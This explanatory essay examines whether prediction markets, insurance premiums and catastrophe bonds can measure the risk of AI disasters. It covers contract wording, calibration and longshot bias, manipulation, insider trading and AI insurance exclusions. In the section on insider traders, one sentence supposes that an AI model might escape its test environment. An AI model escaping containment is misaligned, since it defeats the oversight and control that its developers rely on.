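More money goes into contracts on AI companies' fortunes. On October 10, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that real money was pricing "a 94% chance the AI trade holds through December". The rules, which ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* copies in full, are much narrower than that. At least three of these six things must happen within 90 days of the contract's period, which ends on December 31:

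- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- A fund that holds semiconductor shares closes 40% below its high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The hourly rent of an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, stays at $1 or less for five days.
- Shares in one of five other hardware companies, among them the chipmaker TSMC and the server maker Super Micro, close 50% below their high.

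The price had been falling all year, and it dropped from 21% on June 3 to 12% on August 23, according to Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*. Then AI shares crashed. Nvidia closed on November 20 at $125.53, 47% below its October high, according to Richter (2026), *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*. Another fall of about 6% would have met the first condition. Instead the shares jumped when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, and on December 1 they were nearly 40% below the peak, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks much the same companies as the fund in the rules, had lost 45%, so the second condition had probably been met.

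A third condition may have been met before the contract opened, because Super Micro's shares lost well over half their value between March 2024 and November 2025. The rules are unclear about whether such an old fall counts. If it does, and the shares have stayed that low, one more fall in Nvidia's price before the end of the year would be enough for a payout.

By early December investors had lost trillions of dollars on AI shares and the contract had still not met its conditions, so "the AI trade holds" misdescribes the 94%. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* has a similar title, but its conditions are much easier to meet. A 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, is enough if it happens within three months and major news outlets attribute it to an AI bubble bursting. That question stood at 45% in December 2025. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 18.4%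 between October 6 and November 20, so the answer may depend on whether news outlets blame a bursting AI bubble. On December 1 *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* described opinion as divided.

The same article reports a study by academics at Cambridge and London Business School that estimated a probability of up to 97% that the US stock market was in a bubble at the end of September. This is compatible with the 6% figure, since a bubble can last for years before it bursts.

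The 6% is much lower than the 58% chance of default within five years that swaps implied for CoreWeave on October 15, mainly because it covers a much shorter period, as CoreWeave's bankruptcy contract did. At the default rate behind the 58%, the chance of a default in the 82 days from October 10 to the end of the year is only about 4%. Conversely, a 6% chance in every 82 days would add up to about 75% over five years. The two figures also cover different events, since CoreWeave isn't among the companies named in the rules and could default without meeting any of the six conditions. A 6% price for such a short period was not especially reassuring, even before allowing for the bias and locked-up money that distort prices near zero.

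Few people set that price. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) lists 235 traders and about $85,000 of open interest, the money staked on the outcome. Only around $15,000 was on offer in the order book, so one determined buyer could have moved the price a long way. The contract's trading volume was about $2.3 million by mid-June, but volume counts each contract again every time someone resells it. Between early June and late August, volume grew by only about $74,000. By comparison, Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's IPO had drawn $6 million by October 28, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*.

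### A pause and a resignation

On the same day as the 6%, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the 40% "far too high" for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore. It did not give the trading volume or define a pause. AI companies train many models at once, and a lab might stop its largest run for two days, or suspend one method while continuing with others, without telling anyone. A trader who expected a brief halt and one who expected none could both have accepted a price of 40 cents, depending on how they read the rules. An investor worried about demand for chips needed to know the chance of a long halt, which must have been lower than the chance of any halt.

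Polymarket's contract on Huang leaving Nvidia by the end of 2027 has a clearer rule. According to More's *Nvidia stock erases most Jensen Huang return gains*, it pays only if Huang or Nvidia officially announces his departure, and media reports don't count. The contract opened at about 20% on the day he returned and reached about 51% on December 4, after he testified to a Senate committee. An official announcement is easy to verify, so traders can focus on whether Huang will leave. But the price doesn't reflect the chance that he loses control of the company and keeps his title.

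### Which disasters can an exchange list?

US law has no general ban on contracts about disasters. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* describes the relevant provision of the Commodity Exchange Act, under which the CFTC may block an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. The agency can add similar activities by rule.

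The CFTC has applied this power unevenly. According to the history in its June 2026 proposal (CFTC, 2026), the agency rejected election contracts from the exchange Nadex in 2012 and from Kalshi in 2023. A court overturned the second decision. The agency proposed new restrictions in 2024 and withdrew them in 2026.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final version of its June proposal on event contracts, which takes effect in 60 days. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The agency will have 90 days to review a contract, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* explains that, under the June proposal,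 a contract "involves" an activity if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity. Under that proposal, contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination were "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest.

Nothing on the list mentions AI or accidents, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a contract on an AI malfunction that destroys $1 billion of property. The CFTC could block a contract that also pays when criminals use AI to shut down a power grid, because the payout would depend on an unlawful act. It could also block one that pays when a terrorist uses AI to make a weapon. US exchanges therefore have a legal reason to exclude misuse from their contracts. The price would then reflect only part of the risk, and someone who read only the contract's title would not know that it left out misuse.

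Exchanges may also be in legal disputes with states, several of which argue that prediction markets are unlicensed gambling businesses. Courts have disagreed on the question. In October the CFTC proposed to define event contracts explicitly as swaps, which fall under federal law. Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) explains that the agency considers them swaps even when the event has no inherent financial consequence. If the courts accept that view, states will find it hard to block AI disaster contracts.

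Kalshi doesn't list contracts that settle directly on a death, a stricter policy than the law requires. The policy caused a dispute in early 2026 over a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. After American and Israeli strikes killed him, Kalshi settled the contract at its last price before his death instead of paying holders of "yes" contracts $1, and they protested. An AI disaster contract on Kalshi would presumably have to settle on dollars of damage, not deaths. Polymarket, whose main site directs US customers to a separate one, has a category of contracts on Iran.

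### Could a contract pay someone to cause the disaster?

The usual moral objection to such contracts is that a person who holds "yes" on a disaster profits when it happens, and might help cause it. In 2003 this objection ended the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design for the Pentagon's research agency. The market would have let traders bet on political events in the Middle East. Two senators attacked it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

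Defenders reply that anyone able to cause a disaster already has better ways to profit from it. A trader who held every "yes" contract on the AI bubble in June would have received about $85,000 if they paid out, minus what the contracts cost. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20, so someone who had sold $10 million of borrowed shares would have made about $1.4 million that day. Nobody proposes to ban that kind of trade on the grounds that a saboteur might use it.

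The reply is convincing for mass-casualty events, which are difficult to cause and bring enormous penalties. It is weaker for events that one person or a few people can easily bring about. Huang could settle the contract on his own departure with a single statement, and a handful of executives could decide whether Anthropic paused its training. People who know the plans but don't make the decision can profit too. DeFi Rate reports that one trader made over $400,000 by predicting when US forces would capture Maduro, which led to accusations of insider trading. Such trades at least make the price more accurate, unless the insider changes the decision to suit the bet.

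The reply also depends on the contracts staying small. Hardly anyone would cause a disaster to win $85,000, but that is also too little to get many experts to spend a month studying the risk. If exchanges attracted enough money to reward careful research, the prize for sabotage would grow too. Exchanges could cap each trader's winnings, which would reduce the incentive for sabotage and still let many small traders contribute what they know. A cap works only if many people have something to contribute, and even the bubble contract, which got far more publicity than any contract on an AI disaster, had only 235 traders.

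## How accurate are prediction markets on unlikely and distant events?

Even a carefully worded contract gives a useful forecast only if its price is close to the event's true probability. Prediction markets do well on questions that resolve within days, such as the next interest-rate decision. They do worse on events that are unlikely or years away, and an AI disaster is probably both.

### Two ways to score a price

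A market is calibrated if events priced at 20 cents happen 20% of the time, events priced at 70 cents 70% of the time, and so on. A single contract can't show this, so researchers sort thousands of resolved contracts by price and count how many in each group paid out.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

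A market can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Of the six topics on Kalshi, politics had the best Brier score, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration. Its prices differed from the actual frequencies by about 12 percentage points on average. Sports had a worse Brier score, 0.185, but its prices were off by less than one point. Political prices separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones well, but they were too close to 50 cents.

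The Brier score also barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who always says 1% will score only 0.00008 worse on average than one who always says 0.1%, even though the 1% estimate is ten times too high.

### What happens to contracts under 10 cents

Betting prices tend to overstate the chance of unlikely outcomes and understate the chance of likely ones. Researchers have documented this favourite-longshot bias in betting markets since 1949, and it is large on Kalshi. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses 313,972 prices from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

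A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is overpriced by only two cents, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data converts a 5-cent price to a probability of about 3.4%. But it gives a negative probability for a 1-cent price, so it can't correct the very low prices that matter most for catastrophes.

The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers who paid under 10 cents lost about 19% of their money, but even with that many trades, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The paper's figures imply that these buyers paid an average of about 1.2 cents for contracts that paid out about 1.0% of the time.

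The result also depends on how contracts are weighted. Buyers of long shots lost 6% if every contract has equal weight, but gained 4% if the contracts on one event, such as all the candidates in an election, count together as one observation. Results vary even more by topic. Per dollar spent, buyers of long shots lost 46% in politics and 72% in finance, but gained 25% on the weather. In technology, the category closest to AI, they lost 19%, with an interval that again includes zero. An analyst who wanted to correct the price of an AI disaster contract would have little reason to choose one of these figures over another.

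### Why do long shots cost too much?

One explanation is that people overestimate small probabilities. A model by Bürgi and colleagues, in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small chances, reproduced the losses on Kalshi. Another is that some people knowingly overpay for a small chance of a big win, as with lottery tickets. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence of this from racetracks and lotteries. It also describes a theory in which the bias depends on how much private information bettors have relative to noise. That balance shifts as news arrives, so the bias can change as resolution approaches.

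Sellers' costs could also keep long-shot prices high. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of long shots lost money at every level of experience, in markets with no reported fees, and in events where sellers had to put up less cash. People who bought long shots month after month did no worse than occasional buyers, so the losses don't come mainly from a small group of unusually bad gamblers. These results don't identify the cause, but they suggest that an exchange could not remove the bias just by cutting fees or waiting for its customers to gain experience.

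### Money locked up for years

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that prices on the exchange Intrade were reasonably calibrated shortly before resolution but significantly biased for events further off. For contracts with more than 100 days to run, the bias was 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

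Le finds the same pattern in recent data. He estimates a slope, b, that links the price to the actual frequency:

log-odds of the event = b × log-odds implied by the price

A calibration slope of 1 is perfect, and a higher slope means that prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Ignoring a constant that is usually small, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a chance of about 5% at a slope of 1.32, and about 2% at 1.73, the slope for political contracts more than a month ahead. Le leaves out trades below 5 cents, and his last group combines contracts with five weeks left and contracts with years left.

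The main explanation for the effect of distance is that bets lock up traders' money until the contract settles, which could keep the earlier five-year contract on an impossible event at 18 cents. If cash elsewhere earns 5% a year, a certain $1 paid in three years is worth 1 / 1.05³, or 86.4 cents, today. So with a three-year contract that pays no interest, a trader earns more by holding cash than by betting against an impossible event, unless "yes" costs more than 13.6 cents.

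*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* reports that "no" traded for months at about 96 cents on Polymarket in the market *Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?* Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming within the year, but buyers of "no" also stood to earn about 4% for locking up their money for most of the year.

The same work estimates that, for Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between the average payout and the price grew by about six cents for each additional year until settlement. Adjusting for the cost of locked-up money removed between 48% and 88% of that growth. However, the sample excludes contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which are the ones where the unlikely outcome happened. This makes the near-certain side look safer than it was.

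Some venues now pay interest on stakes. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on open positions as well as cash. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that also offers contracts from other exchanges, pays 3.13% on the value of forecast contracts. Polymarket pays 4%, but in March 2026 it did so on only 13 political events, none about AI. The table shows how these rates change the three-year example, assuming the price of "no" rises steadily towards $1.

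| Where the trader buys "no" | Interest on the stake | "Yes" price above which correcting it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, events outside its list | None | 13.6 cents |
| Interactive Brokers | 3.13% | 5.2 cents |
| Kalshi | 3.5% | 4.2 cents |
| Polymarket, listed political events | 4% | 2.8 cents |

Kalshi's interest is a big improvement, but a price of 4 cents on an impossible event is still far too high for studying catastrophes. That price also depends on what else the trader could do with the money. Selling "yes" on Kalshi beats a 4% bond at prices above about 1.4 cents, but a trader who expects 10% a year from shares would sell only above about 17 cents. Kalshi can change its rate at any time and pays interest only to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. Its contracts can't trade below 1 cent.

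Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the effect of interest by simulating markets with language models as traders. Moving resolution from four days away to two years away biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, far less than Page and Clemen had found. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The simulated traders may be more rational than real ones, and they all had the same information at both time horizons. There wasn't yet enough real data to settle the question when Maresca wrote, because Kalshi began paying interest only in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025.

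Polymarket also lets traders get some of their stakes back early when a question has several answers and only one can be right. Suppose a question lists seven ranges for the number of people AI disasters will kill over three years, with "none" as the eighth answer. At most one range can be correct, so a trader who holds "no" on all seven will collect at least $6. Polymarket can release that $6 immediately, which leaves only one dollar locked up. The formula in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* implies that each range's price could then fall to about 2 cents. But someone who added up the seven prices to estimate the total chance of a disaster would still get almost 14%.

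### How many events would confirm a 0.1% forecast?

Even if a market removed all these distortions and priced a disaster at 0.1%, we would need many independent events with the same forecast to test that price against a rival estimate of 1%.

If each of n events has a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none happens is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 events, so if none of 299 happened, that would be fair evidence against 1%. But if the true chance is 0.1%, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 happens, which would make the test inconclusive. Telling the two rates apart with less than a 5% chance of error either way takes 628 events, where two or fewer happening favors 0.1% and three or more favors 1%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within half its value would take about 15,000 events.

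At one AI disaster contract a year, that would take 628 years. The Polymarket results for weather and politics show that accuracy on one subject can't be assumed on another, so pooling contracts on unrelated subjects wouldn't necessarily show how accurate the AI disaster contracts are.

Researchers also can't treat each trade as independent evidence, because thousands of trades on one contract all depend on the same outcome. Le found that accounting for this made his standard errors about 50 times larger, as if he had 1/2,500 as many trades. Contracts on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths from AI have the same weakness, since one disaster could settle them all.

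### Thin trading and manipulation

Distant contracts seem to benefit most from heavy trading. Among 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that Asterisk classified as potentially useful to the public, more trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but the relationship was not statistically significant in shorter ones. Bürgi and colleagues found the favourite-longshot bias in closing prices at every level of trading volume, with only the least-traded fifth of contracts noticeably worse.

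*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that in its first few days, a Manifold market that will resolve in a year provides almost no information beyond the base rate, the usual frequency of such events. Most of a market's eventual accuracy comes from the first thousand units of trading. For a new market on AI killing a million people, there isn't even a base rate to use.

The Manifold series that priced 10,000 deaths from AI at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55% shows why such mistakes persist. A trader could have bought "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 44. The pair cost 99 and would pay at least 100 whatever happened. But the guaranteed profit was only 1% after nearly four years, and Manifold's automated market maker would have moved the prices against the trader from the first purchase, so correcting the inconsistency was hardly worth anyone's time.

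Thin markets are also easier to manipulate, though manipulation mostly failed in early experiments. In a laboratory market that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in a 2006 paper, some traders earned more if the price ended high. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 US election campaign. Prices moved but soon returned close to their previous levels.

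In a larger experiment reported in 2025, however, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 Manifold markets and could still detect the effects 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders. This experiment seems the closest match for AI disaster contracts, because few people trade them and there is no poll or official forecast to help traders correct the price.

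Manipulating such a contract could be cheap. Suppose informed traders think a disaster has a 5% chance, and an AI company wants the price to be 1 cent before it sells shares. Selling 100,000 "yes" contracts at 1 cent would tie up $99,000 and lose $4,000 on average. Others could profit by buying from the company, but only if they noticed and had money to spare.

Traders can also manipulate how a market is resolved. In 2025, traders who held "yes" on a US–Ukraine mineral deal pushed for a payout based on an apparent February agreement that had since collapsed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says the traders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few holders of the UMA cryptocurrency were voting. It calls this the one case it knows of in which the voting system truly broke down.

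### Traders who already know

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, says OpenAI identified neither the employee nor the trades. The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts on events involving OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts staked over $309,000. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show who owned the accounts.

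OpenAI had recently changed its policy to ban such bets explicitly. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms and other businesses and found that few companies have done the same (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Kalshi also investigates suspicious wins. In October it was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026).

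Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people seeking information. Some of the best evidence comes from bets on military events. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, identified 152 Polymarket accounts that had placed long-shot bets on such events and won 97.2% of the time on average. When one of these accounts bet on US action in Iran hours before the bombing began, two copycats followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. The win rate probably overstates the accounts' skill, since the group was looking for accounts that had won long-shot bets. The bets also came only hours before the events, too late for most preventive measures.

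Insiders can make the price of an unlikely event less accurate even when they have no information, because sellers charge extra in case a buyer knows something. Suppose that sellers offer many contracts that each pay $1 if an event with a 1% chance happens, and that one in fifty goes to a buyer who knows that the event will happen. Those contracts always pay, and 1% of the others do too, so sellers have to charge nearly 3 cents to break even. A reader who takes that price as the probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of three when no insider is buying.

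Insiders can't know the date of an accident in advance, as they can with a product launch, but staff at an AI company may know that a model failed a safety test or escaped its test environment last week. OpenAI's ban is a reasonable way to protect its secrets and other traders, but it also keeps many of the best-informed people out of any market on the company's own accidents.

### When the price prevents the event

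A regulator might watch the price of a disaster contract and act if it rose too high. This would be a good use of the market, but the price would then partly reflect whether traders expected the regulator to prevent the disaster.

Suppose that an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if nobody intervenes, and that a contract pays $1 if the disaster happens. The regulator intervenes whenever the contract's price is above 10 cents, which cuts the risk by nine-tenths. Traders who expect intervention will value the contract at 2 cents. But at that price the regulator does nothing, so the risk stays at 20% and the contract is worth 20 cents. If the price rises to 20 cents, the regulator intervenes and the contract is worth 2 cents again. No price therefore matches what the contract is worth once the regulator has responded to it.

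The problem disappears if the regulator sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't when the price is exactly 10 cents. With a 56% chance of intervention, the overall risk is 10% and the price is accurate. But if the risk without action is 50% and traders expect intervention 89% of the time, the overall risk is also 10%. The price would be 10 cents in both cases, so the regulator couldn't use it to tell a serious risk from an extreme one.

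Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), using the examples of bank supervisors who watch the prices of banks' securities and directors who watch their company's share price. They found that when decision-makers rely on prices, the prices adjust to reflect the expected response and may become less informative. They also found that the market's information and the decision-maker's own information complement each other. In the AI example, a price of 2 cents could mean that the system is safe, or that it is dangerous and traders expect the regulator to step in. The regulator can tell which if it has good safety tests of its own, but not from the price alone.

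This makes prediction markets a poor substitute for inspecting AI systems, though they could still supplement inspections. It also distorts the record that researchers use to judge calibration. If several contracts trade at 20 cents, regulators respond and no disaster follows, the prices will look like false alarms, even if each one accurately reflected the risk had regulators done nothing.

To estimate the risk without intervention, an exchange could instead list a conditional contract, which pays $1 if the disaster happens and cancels all bets if the regulator intervenes. But a regulator that has its own information will tend to hold back when that information is reassuring, so traders would price the contract for those safer cases. The price would then be too low for the dangerous cases, in which the regulator most needs to know the risk of doing nothing. Conditional questions have also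 had little practical use so far. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried them but that potential users of the forecasts didn't adopt them.

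## Can insurance and catastrophe bonds put a price on AI harm?

Few people trade contracts on AI disasters, so one buyer can move the price. Insurers put up far more money and can refuse to sell a policy until the customer lets them test its systems. The premium an AI company pays should therefore reflect a fairly well-informed judgement by an insurer that loses money if it is wrong. But a premium also covers things other than the chance of a loss, and for rare disasters these can make up most of the premium.

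### What goes into a premium

To price a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer then adds the return that shareholders want on the capital it needs for bad years. It also charges more if it is unsure of its estimate.

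The cost of capital depends on whether customers have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells this policy to 100 companies whose accidents are unrelated. It expects one claim a year, and $40 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 290. Premiums supply part of that money and shareholders supply the rest. If the shareholders want a return eight percentage points above the safe interest rate, the insurer has to charge about $122,000 per policy.

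Now suppose all 100 companies rely on the same AI model and have accidents only when it fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss per policy is still $100,000, but the insurer needs $1 billion to pay every claim at once, so it has to charge about $833,000 per policy. If the chance of failure were 0.1%, an insurer that kept enough money to pay every claim would still charge about $750,000. To estimate the chance of failure from the $833,000 premium, an analyst would need to know the insurer's cost of capital almost exactly. If that cost is eight percentage points, the premium implies a 1% chance of failure, and if it is nine, the premium implies 0.08%.

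Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for AI systems that act with little supervision:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The adjustments cover the system's design, the industry it works in and the risk that one cause leads to many claims. Because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide, insurers would estimate severity by attacking the system to see how badly it can fail, and probability by running it through simulated work and counting failures. That could work for mistakes that happen once in a thousand tasks, but it can't measure a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster. The report acknowledges that uncertainty is greatest for losses that hit many customers at once. Several of its contributors work for companies that sell insurance, including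 one that specialises in AI.

Insurers also charge extra because customers know their own risks better than insurers do. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, careful companies may decide it is too high and leave, so the insurer has to assume that the remaining customers are riskier than average.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers and governments can pass disaster risk on to investors by sponsoring a catastrophe bond. The sponsor sets up a company solely for the deal, which sells the bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year the sponsor pays investors a spread on top of the interest from those assets. If a disaster meets the bond's written condition, called the trigger, the sponsor takes some or all of the principal. Otherwise the investors get it back at the end. Since the money is already set aside, the sponsor doesn't have to worry that investors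 will be bankrupt when it needs the money.

Suppose a $100 million bond pays 6% a year over safe rates, and a modelling firm puts its expected loss at 2% a year. Investors receive $6 million a year more than they would from safe assets and expect to lose $2 million, so they come out $4 million ahead on average. The 2% comes from the firm's model. Someone who saw only the 6% could not work it out, because investors would also want 6% if they expected to lose 1% and wanted five points of compensation for the risk, or expected to lose 5% and wanted one.

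Investors compare bonds by their multiple (the spread divided by the expected loss), which is 3 in this example. Artemis, a news service that tracks these bonds, gives the average multiple for each spring's new issues in its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The table shows the expected loss an analyst would infer from a 6% spread in each year.

| Second quarter of | Average multiple | Expected loss inferred from a 6% spread |
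|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.23 | 2.7% |
| 2023 | 4.82 | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| 2026 | 2.29 | 2.6% |

Catastrophe bond prices changed between 2023 and 2026 because investors had more money to put into the bonds and accepted lower returns for the same modelled risk, not because storms had become twice as likely. Lane Financial, a firm quoted by Artemis, found that by December 2025 multiples were at or below the bottom of their range over the past 25 years.

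The average multiple of 2.29 also misleads for rare events. In the second quarter of 2026, some catastrophe bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10, so dividing their spreads by 2.29 would overstate the expected loss more than fourfold. Corporate bond prices likewise overstated the risk of default most for the safest companies. Investors want to be paid for putting their money at risk even when they will almost certainly get it back.

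### The pandemic bonds

The bond's price also depends on its trigger, and the standard example of a bad trigger is the one in the World Bank's pandemic bonds. In July 2017 the bank sold $320 million of these bonds, along with $105 million of swaps on the same risks, to pay for fighting outbreaks in the poorest countries. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, the riskier class had a modelled loss of 7.74% a year and paid 11.5%, while the safer class had a modelled loss of 3.57% and paid 6.9%. The bonds therefore paid 1.5 and 1.9 times their modelled losses. Both multiples are lower than any in the table above, so investors don't always charge extra for a new kind of risk.

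The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what a coronavirus outbreak had to do before investors lost anything:

- last at least 12 weeks
- kill 250 people in developing countries
- kill at least 20 people in each of two or more countries
- have laboratory confirmation for over 20% of its cases
- be growing exponentially in developing countries

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that had killed almost 1,400 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo by June 2019, because only four people had died across the border in Uganda. During the Covid pandemic, the firm that checked the trigger reported on April 9, 2020 that cases in developing countries were not yet growing fast enough for a payout. A week later it found that they had been growing fast enough since March 31. The bonds and swaps paid out $195.84 million, all of which had reached the 64 recipient countries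 by the end of September. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, called the approach "a dumb idea" in a private email in February 2020.

The price was a fairly good forecast of the payout. Bids for the riskier class were about 45 to 55 cents on the dollar in late February 2020 and as low as 5 cents on March 2, more than six weeks before the trigger was confirmed. Some bids for the safer class fell to between 75 and 80 cents, although a coronavirus could cost its holders at most 16.67% of their principal. Buyers in a crisis evidently wanted a discount larger than the worst loss Covid could cause. Even an accurate price would have measured the chance of meeting all five conditions for a payout, which is lower than the chance of a deadly pandemic.

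Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, suggest that the growth condition may have arisen because investors wanted firm proof that an outbreak was still getting worse. They warn that a trigger based on officials' judgement instead is hard to model and can lead investors to demand a higher risk premium. Hurricane bonds avoid this problem because weather agencies measure storms. Jamaica's latest bond has an expected loss of 2.48% and pays investors 6.75%, and its trigger is a storm's central pressure, according to the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*. There is no comparable way to measure how far an AI system was responsible for a disaster.

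### What cyber bonds suggest about AI

Cyberattacks resemble AI accidents in that one software flaw can hurt thousands of companies, and insurers have little past data to work from. Araullo reports in *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens* that the insurer Beazley sold what it describes as the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023 and now has $670 million of these bonds in place.

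Investors at first charged heavily for cyber risk because it was unfamiliar. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives multiples of expected loss of 10.5 to 11.3 on Beazley's 2024 bonds and 5.1 to 8.5 on its latest bonds, against an average of 2.97 for property bonds in 2025. Part of the remaining gap exists because Beazley's bonds cover unlikely events, which carry high multiples even when the risk is familiar. The rating agency AM Best thinks investors may still charge extra for novelty, while Gallagher Securities, which arranges such deals, thinks this premium had largely disappeared by late 2025.

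A bond with a 1% expected loss pays 11% at a multiple of 11 and 5% at a multiple of 5. If AI bonds followed the same path, their spreads could halve within two years just because investors had got used to them, and a reader might mistake this for AI becoming safer.

### Who insures AI harm now?

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policies covering it don't mention AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. Insurers are now deciding whether to keep covering that risk. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for US insurers released optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, including cover for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

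Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Berkley's wording, which would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and notes that AIG had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that such exclusions would be a "backward step".

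Cyber insurers have gone the other way, and many now state that they cover attacks involving AI. The limits can be low, however. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Specialist AI insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it were available. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

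Insurers publicise these limits more readily than their premiums, and you cannot infer a probability from a limit alone. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more for insurance that covers generative AI, but buyers' willingness to pay is weak evidence of how large insurers think the risk is.

### What does a refusal mean?

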